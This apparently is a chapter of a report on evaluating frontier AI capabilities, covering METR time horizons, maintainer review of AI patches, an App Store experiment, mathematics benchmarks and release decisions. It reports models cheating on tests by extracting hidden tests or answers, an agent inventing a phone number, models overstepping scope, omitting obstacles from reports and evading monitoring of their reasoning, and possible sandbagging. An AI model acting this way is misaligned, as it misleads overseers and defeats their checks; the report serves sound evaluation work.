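The time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. Unlike a benchmark percentage, it shows how large a job the model can handle and isn't capped at 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that METR assembled the tasks to be indicative of work that could help with AI research. The first suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded it to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight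 hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks under the same conditions as the agents, then averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. An agent then attempts each task about six times.

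To turn the results into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The equation given by METR (2026) can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Setting it to 80% instead gives

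80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

On the older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the corresponding horizons were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes, which gives a steeper slope of about 0.85. The table shows the success rates that the two curves predict.

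| Time the task takes a person | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 18% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has a much longer 50% horizon, but its advantage is all on long tasks, so it offers no advantage on 15-minute jobs. Long tasks matter more to a developer worried about automated research, because an agent that finishes a day's work 43% of the time is useful to anyone who can check the result and try again.

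A horizon describes a model's average performance on tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks can differ widely. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the code. An employee who knows a project well might do a "two-hour" task much faster, so a model with a two-hour horizon might not be able to do what that employee does in two hours. METR adds that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, which involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

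### How far the numbers depend on the method

The curve can give a model a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve, as one of METR's own checks showed. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours.

This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there are strong evidence against it. A shallower curve fits those failures better, but it also predicts more success on very long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. Without the failures, the curve could be steeper, so the 50% horizon fell while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

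METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data for Opus 4.6. Estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. A version that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that much of the difference between the two slopes above may be noise. Those slopes also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

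The choice of tasks affects the result even more than the curve does. Leaving out the few public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include several that were timed or estimated too high by chance, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best models.

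Human time may also be a poor scale of difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty for models hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

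This affects forecasts because a doubling time treats every doubling as the same amount of progress, so models crossing the flat stretch would have appeared to improve faster than they did. The horizon is still a reasonable summary of the data, and Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing it with plots that show where the scale is uneven.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. AISI found that Sol was one of several models that tried similar things in its cyber tests, but in METR's suite the cheating drastically changed the result.

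| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each method has a flaw. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may have found the shortcut first. The value of 11.3 hours could therefore be too low, and for a safety decision an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Two of the three values are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its suite unreliable.

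METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on a comparison with other models and partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, and warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

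To get a cleaner result, METR would have to close each loophole and rerun the affected tasks. An evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks, and a capable model may find new loopholes. METR believes the wording of instructions influences how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might reduce cheating without any change to the tests.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Passing the tests, even without cheating, shows only that the code does what the tests check. Project maintainers also want code that others can read and change later, with its own documentation and tests.

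METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, one per issue, of which four had passed the tests. None of the 15 was ready to merge into the project's official code.

All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each patch. Maintainers had originally spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue, so the agent saved perhaps two-thirds of the work, not counting review time.

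The reviewers accepted none of the patches, but there were only four. By the formula for repeated failures, that result is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53%. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

METR published a larger study in March 2026 that dealt with much of this. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

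The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their SWE-bench scores.

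The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points, so the true figure could be from 55% to 81%, and the model in the example could have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, so the exact size of the gap is less certain than it appears, although the gap is too large for the uncertainty to account for.

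Maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests, some for bad style and others because they broke other code or didn't repair the fault. The style problems may be easy to fix. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the patch, and METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't pass review. Newer models have long surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent one in the study.

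It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores did, but among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4 points a year, well within the margin of error.

The gap may help explain why METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A patch that passes the tests but needs half an hour of repairs doesn't much help a developer who could have written it in an hour.

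How much the gap matters before release depends on the danger being evaluated. An attacker doesn't need documentation, so an exploit only has to work. In automated AI research, a throwaway experiment only has to run correctly once, but code that a company's researchers build on for months has to meet something like the maintainers' standard. Test scores are likely to overstate what a model can contribute to this longer-lived code.

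### Publishing an app

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. An agent that could finish a job may fail because a website requires proof that it is human, and the checker gives it the same zero as an agent that lacks the ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose running a few long tasks in the real world instead. People can help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts closely read the records of each run.

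In their first experiment, published in May 2026, the researchers asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle the rest of the process, which includes security certificates, a published privacy policy, and Apple's forms and review.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent failed to recall where to find login details it had been given earlier.

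The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, without being instructed to, it found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

A pass-or-fail result would not have shown this, or some of the agent's undesirable behaviour. The agent made up a phone number when filling in Apple's form. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing, so acceptance by a real institution is also an imperfect measure of quality.

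Reading the transcripts is just as useful for ordinary benchmarks. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at cyber tasks. One agent refused to cooperate in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A reader who saw only the success rates would have mistaken all of these for lack of skill.

One success in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the agent would succeed more than 5% of the time. Establishing a rate of 80% would take 14 straight successes, which would cost up to $1,000 each and put 14 test apps through Apple's review queue.

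For the same reason, such experiments can't rank models. Chance differences between runs may be larger than differences between the models. Kapoor and colleagues recommend the experiments as an early warning of what agents may soon do widely, and want evaluators to report every human intervention so that readers can judge how much the agent did alone. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it. Once someone has set up the accounts and software, the same agent can submit one app after another, and Apple may need new rules to handle the volume.

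## Mathematical reasoning tests

Mathematics gives evaluators an unusually strict standard of success, because a single broken step invalidates a proof. They can compare a final answer with a key, ask mathematicians to grade a written proof, or have software check a formal one.

### Three ways to check an answer

Comparing final answers is the fastest way to mark a mathematics test. On the AIME, an American school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it instantly. Proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, according to a post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. FrontierMath, the expert-level benchmark that AISI used in its study of token budgets, is also marked only on the final answer.

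A right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, although the method is invalid. A model is more likely to calculate the first few cases and guess the pattern without proving that it continues. That is fine for anyone who only needs the number, but a score based on final answers then overstates how well the model can prove things.

The grader can also make mistakes. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, describes a grading error it found on one problem in January 2026. After regrading the problem, Epoch credited five configurations of OpenAI's models with solving it.

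Human graders can check a model's reasoning as well as its answer. In July 2025, three former IMO medallists independently graded an unreleased OpenAI model's proofs and gave it 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal (The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). But graders make mistakes, especially on research problems. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, mathematicians set ten problems that they had solved but not published. OpenAI was confident in one of its model's proofs until experts judged it incorrect (Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*).

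Good grading takes a lot of expert time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof's second round, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems. Each submission had two or three referees, so the round needed 78 to 117 reviews. The organisers would have to repeat this work for every new model.

Formal proofs avoid most of the labour of checking by hand. The prover writes the argument in a language such as Lean, which breaks it into steps so basic that a small program, called the kernel, can check every one. Errors can still enter when someone translates the problem into Lean. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgot this might write "(a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers" and expect it to be true. A model could correctly disprove it with a = 3 and b = 5, because the left side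 is then 5, not 3.

Adamczewski and Bloom give a real example, a conjecture about the density of sets of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that a set contains. Mathematicians define density in several ways. An AI agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Lean can confirm both results, but it can't determine which version the problem's author intended.

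A formal proof can also differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If so, the result is right, but the software hasn't checked the written proof.

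### FrontierMath Tier 4

In 2024, developers were still reporting scores on grade-school mathematics problems. By July 2025, models had saturated those tests, as well as the AIME and a high-school set called MATH. Epoch designed FrontierMath to take longer to saturate, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems.

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

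The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Epoch had earlier known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems, and had conservatively estimated that 10% had errors (Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*).

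Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose for all models while rankings stayed broadly similar, as rankings did in the ImageNet retest. Part of the rise comes from the fixes, because a faulty answer key can mark a correct answer wrong.

However, the repairs can't explain most of the rise. A score of 5% on the original set means two or three solved problems. Even if the best model at launch had solved three of the 31 problems that Epoch left unchanged, and would also have solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 15 out of 43, or 35%.

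Differences in set-up may explain some of the rest, since FrontierMath scores rise with the token budget. Chance also affects the scores, because the problem set is small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the old problems, one through the web app and one on Epoch's harness. Both runs scored 13%, but they solved partly different problems, and together they solved 17%.

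The 97.6% figure also fits 40 correct answers out of 41 better than 42 out of 43, which would round to 97.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) states that two Tier 4 problems are public, so the score probably excludes them.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems but only three of the 28, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained it on the answers. Astra's later result is also hard to attribute to contamination if Epoch still holds some problems back, because Astra missed only one problem overall and so must have solved nearly all of the held-back ones.

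### Problems that nobody has solved

Once models correctly answer nearly every question with a known answer, evaluators can turn to open problems, which nobody has solved. A model can't have memorised the solution, and solving one shows directly that it can contribute to research. But there is no answer key, so evaluators need another way to check the result.

Some problems require an object that is hard to find but easy to check. In July 2026, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about systems of polynomials, and said that Claude Fable 5 had helped him find it. Another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains 50 problems of this type, each with a checking program. A solution that the program accepts counts in the headline results only after a mathematician confirms it (Epoch AI's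 *About FrontierMath* (2026)).

This format has serious limits because most open problems ask for a general proof, and a search for a counterexample cannot succeed if none exists. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the benchmark's creators estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind.

Formal proofs let evaluators test a much wider range of questions. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Bloom chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. Epoch's benchmark presents them as 68 Lean statements, each of which a model must prove or disprove. Epoch took 50 from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library maintained by Google DeepMind, and formalised the other 18 itself.

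Epoch checks submissions with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Few coding or cyber tests have a checker that is so hard to cheat. An agent might try to cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, leaving a placeholder in place of a hard step, or switching off part of the checking. Comparator requires the statement and all its definitions to match a trusted copy, rejects placeholders and extra assumptions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

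Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. By the formula for repeated failures, a model that solves none of 68 problems could still have a success rate of up to about 4%, so this run alone doesn't prove that Astra is better than the others.

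Epoch also gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, but doesn't count these towards the score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
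| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its two successes in the official run were not luck. Every solution to the other three problems it solved cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped those attempts before they finished. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, and yielded solutions to only three more problems.

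Having to write proofs in Lean also lowers the scores. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. A model might find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while formalising it.

Formalising proofs is quickly becoming less of an obstacle. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. A model's score on the Erdős problems could therefore rise a lot without any improvement in its mathematical ideas.

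The 68 statements are also not fully independent. Three of them concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each statement covers one value. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add 4 percentage points to a model's score, more than Astra's total score.

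The set is also becoming outdated quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Once those solutions enter training data, Epoch can compare newer models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Many of those 17 solutions came from a single release on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claims some progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI says that most results each came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

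Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. They very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000 on average.

On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true error rate could be higher because checking of the rest is far from finished.

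About 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof, which leaves more than 200 without one. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share with Lean proofs was still about 42% at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

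The release is strong evidence that the model can do research mathematics, since even the formally checked results alone would be remarkable. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that companies announce successes and not failures. OpenAI has given the approximate number of attempts but hasn't published the problems its model failed to solve. Sutherland wants it to publish them. Without them, nobody can tell whether the 4,000 problems were mostly famous or mostly obscure.

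Some of the questions are so specific that some mathematicians also suspect the model chose them itself. If it did, the 9% success rate partly reflects its skill at picking problems it could solve. That skill is useful in research, but it makes the rate a poor predictor of how the model would do on problems other people choose.

A correct proof may contain little that is new. Scientific American describes a result by Astra whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Originality matters a great deal to mathematicians when they assign credit, but it matters less in a capability evaluation, because a working combination of known techniques is enough for an attacker.

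### Mathematics as a sign of general ability

Evaluators can check answers more reliably in mathematics than in any other domain they test, but mathematics has the weakest link to harm. Mathematics tests are therefore useful before deployment mainly if they reveal something about dangerous abilities.

There is some reason to think that mathematical reasoning ability carries over to other tasks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described its IMO model as a general reasoning system, not trained specifically for the competition. The reinforcement learning system behind it also helped train an agent product and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours. Sustained reasoning, checking one's own work and recovering from a failed approach are useful in all of these tasks and in hacking.

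Epoch's Capabilities Index makes the idea of general ability precise. It combines scores from many benchmarks, including FrontierMath, into one number for each model. The calculation gives each model m a single capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

Arenas use the same kind of curve to turn votes into rankings. The curve lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

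The formula also shows why a saturated test adds little. At 97.6%, the quantity α(C − D) is about 3.7. Increasing it by 1 would raise the expected score to 99.1%, less than one extra problem out of 41. The same increase at 50% would raise the expected score to 73%, or about nine more problems. The index needs harder tests, such as the Erdős set, to keep tracking the best models.

The assumption that a model has one overall capability is convenient but only roughly true. A model that is excellent at mathematics and one that is excellent at hacking could have the same capability index, but only the second would need stronger cyber safeguards. A developer could also raise its model's index by training heavily on checkable mathematics problems, without making the model much better at anything else.

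A model that does well on one mathematics test may not do well on other mathematics problems. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but, in the same month, 3% of the Erdős problems. Its results in medicinal chemistry were also uneven, so its FrontierMath score is not a reliable basis for inferring its laboratory skills.

### Whether to keep mathematics among the tests

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a mathematics threshold in the frameworks described earlier, and mathematics isn't among OpenAI's research categories. This is reasonable because a proof alone doesn't threaten thousands of lives, even though mathematics easily meets OpenAI's requirement that a capability be measurable.

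Cryptography is the main exception, because encryption relies on certain calculations being too hard to carry out. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently used Claude Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses, spending $100,000 on tokens. A developer worried about this ability can test for it directly in its cyber evaluations, which would be far more informative than an olympiad score.

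Developers already run mathematics tests before release. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company evaluates models on open research problems during development and found one of its best-known results while testing an unreleased model.

Mathematical reasoning tests can give early warning of a jump in capability. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's mathematicians (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). A jump like that is a good reason to repeat the cyber and biology tests immediately.

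Mathematics tests can also show whether developers put enough effort into their other tests. Developers want high scores in mathematics, so they have strong reason to use a good harness and a large budget. They have less incentive to do so when a high score would bring restrictions, as in cybersecurity. If a developer lets its model work for hours on a theorem but stops its hacking tests after a few minutes, an outside evaluator should ask why. Evaluators should also check for sandbagging if a model excels at long proofs but fails at simple exploits, although it may just have had little training in security.

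The cost is modest if evaluators use problems that can be checked automatically. One run of the Erdős set, which can be, costs at most $20,400 (68 × $300). Written proofs are unsuitable for a release decision because experts can't grade them in time. Nearly eight weeks after OpenAI published its manuscripts, more than half the main results still had no formal proof, while SecureBio had only 22 days between first access and launch.

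Mathematics tests are worth keeping, provided that developers use them only to decide when to test more. A sudden rise in a model's score justifies extra tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers still need to run their usual tests when the score is flat, because a model can get better at hacking through training that teaches it no mathematics.

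## How test results enter release decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer defines a threshold, gathers evidence, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and then chooses safeguards and who gets access. Tests supply only the evidence. The other steps depend on people's choices, so two developers whose models get identical scores could release them on very different terms.

### GPT-6 Astra

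According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI puts a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can either discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. No score can settle whether a target was "well-protected" or an attack "sophisticated", so someone at OpenAI has to decide what the results mean.

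On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI stressed that this assessment was preliminary, but immediately paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model's cyber capabilities before release. OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

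On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began a staged release. Only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The declaration probably changed less than the announcement 25 days earlier, because OpenAI had already introduced many of the stronger safeguards.

Reaching a threshold therefore changed the terms of the release but didn't stop it, and the same was true of the next release. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both at the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and extra alignment checks, but thezvi doubts these would be enough when they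 were most needed.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model's system card places it above one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but below the next, which concerns novel weapons.

Success in tests could show that the model had reached the lower threshold, but Anthropic needed an inability claim to show that it had not reached the higher one. OpenAI was unwilling to make one about Astra's cyber capabilities. A developer that can't support an inability claim should assume that its model may have crossed the higher threshold, even if the model has never done what that threshold describes.

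Capability thresholds cover only some of the reasons for withholding a model. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Both are faults of behaviour, and cyber capability alone would not have stopped the release, since OpenAI had just released a model at the Critical level.

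OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. It behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit obstacles from its reports. A similar problem was one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. However, OpenAI was comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have improved on GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

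A developer can decide in advance which safeguards to apply if a model reaches a cyber capability threshold. It is harder to specify how often a model may exceed its instructions before the developer must withhold it from release, so decisions about behaviour depend even more on judgement.

### When "cannot rule out" is enough

A developer deciding on precautions may need strong evidence that a danger is absent, whereas a scientist claiming a discovery usually needs strong evidence that it is real. The developer's standard is different because missing a real danger can do much more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

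Suppose p is the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. A missed danger costs M, and a false alarm, meaning precautions on a harmless model, costs F. Without precautions, the expected cost is p × M. With precautions that work perfectly, it is (1 − p) × F. Precautions are the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > 1 / (1 + M/F)

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, precautions are justified when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. A developer that thinks its model is probably harmless, but sees a 10% chance that it isn't, should therefore take precautions.

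The same rule shows how good a test must be before a reassuring result is enough. Suppose the developer put the chance of danger at 20% before testing, and the test correctly clears 95% of harmless models. The last column of the table gives the largest share of dangerous models that the test can miss while a clear result still brings the probability of danger below the break-even point.

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Precautions justified above | Highest acceptable miss rate |
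|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17% | 76% |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 19% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.4% |

At a ratio of 20, a test that misses 40% of dangerous models would leave a 9.5% chance that a model with a clear result is dangerous, so the developer still couldn't rule out danger. At a ratio of 1,000, hardly any test would be good enough.

The ratio of 20 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. False alarms can do substantial harm in cybersecurity, because restrictions on a model also keep it from defenders who could use it to find and repair flaws. If a false alarm does a fifth as much harm as a missed danger, the break-even probability rises to 17%.

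The formula also assumes that precautions prevent all the harm. If they prevent only half, a ratio of 20 has the effect of a ratio of 10, and the break-even probability rises to 9%. If they prevent only a tenth, it rises to 33%. Precautions on one model prevent less harm when a rival offers a similar model without them. This is the best argument for letting a developer relax its safeguards in response to competitors, and it also supports rules that cover all developers.

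Treating precautions as all or nothing is another simplification, because each measure has its own drawbacks. Suppose that failing to encrypt a dangerous model's weights is 200 times as bad as encrypting a harmless model's weights needlessly. Encryption is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5%. Withholding a harmless model from every customer is a much worse mistake than encrypting its weights needlessly, so the ratio might be only 4 and the break-even probability 20%. A developer that puts the probability of danger at 10% should encrypt the weights but need not withhold the model. OpenAI's actions fit this pattern, since it tightened security while it was still uncertain and decided about access later.

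When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger, it isn't saying how likely the danger is. A cautious company could say this about almost every new model, and a company in a hurry could claim to have ruled a danger out after a few weak tests. The phrase is most useful if the developer has said beforehand what evidence would rule the danger out.

The least realistic assumption may be that whoever makes the decision bears all the losses from a mistake. A developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through delays and lost sales, while the public suffers most of the harm from a missed danger. If a missed danger does society 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the developer bears only a tenth of that harm, the ratio for the developer is 2. Its break-even probability is then 33%, and it would release models that society would want it to restrict, which is a reason for outsiders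 to check the decision.

### What outside evaluators can check

Outsiders can check a developer's conclusion only as far as their access allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, and combines them into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

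| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including versions without refusals or safety classifiers, and the model's written reasoning | System prompt, topics in the training data, a summary of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, and the probability of each token | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
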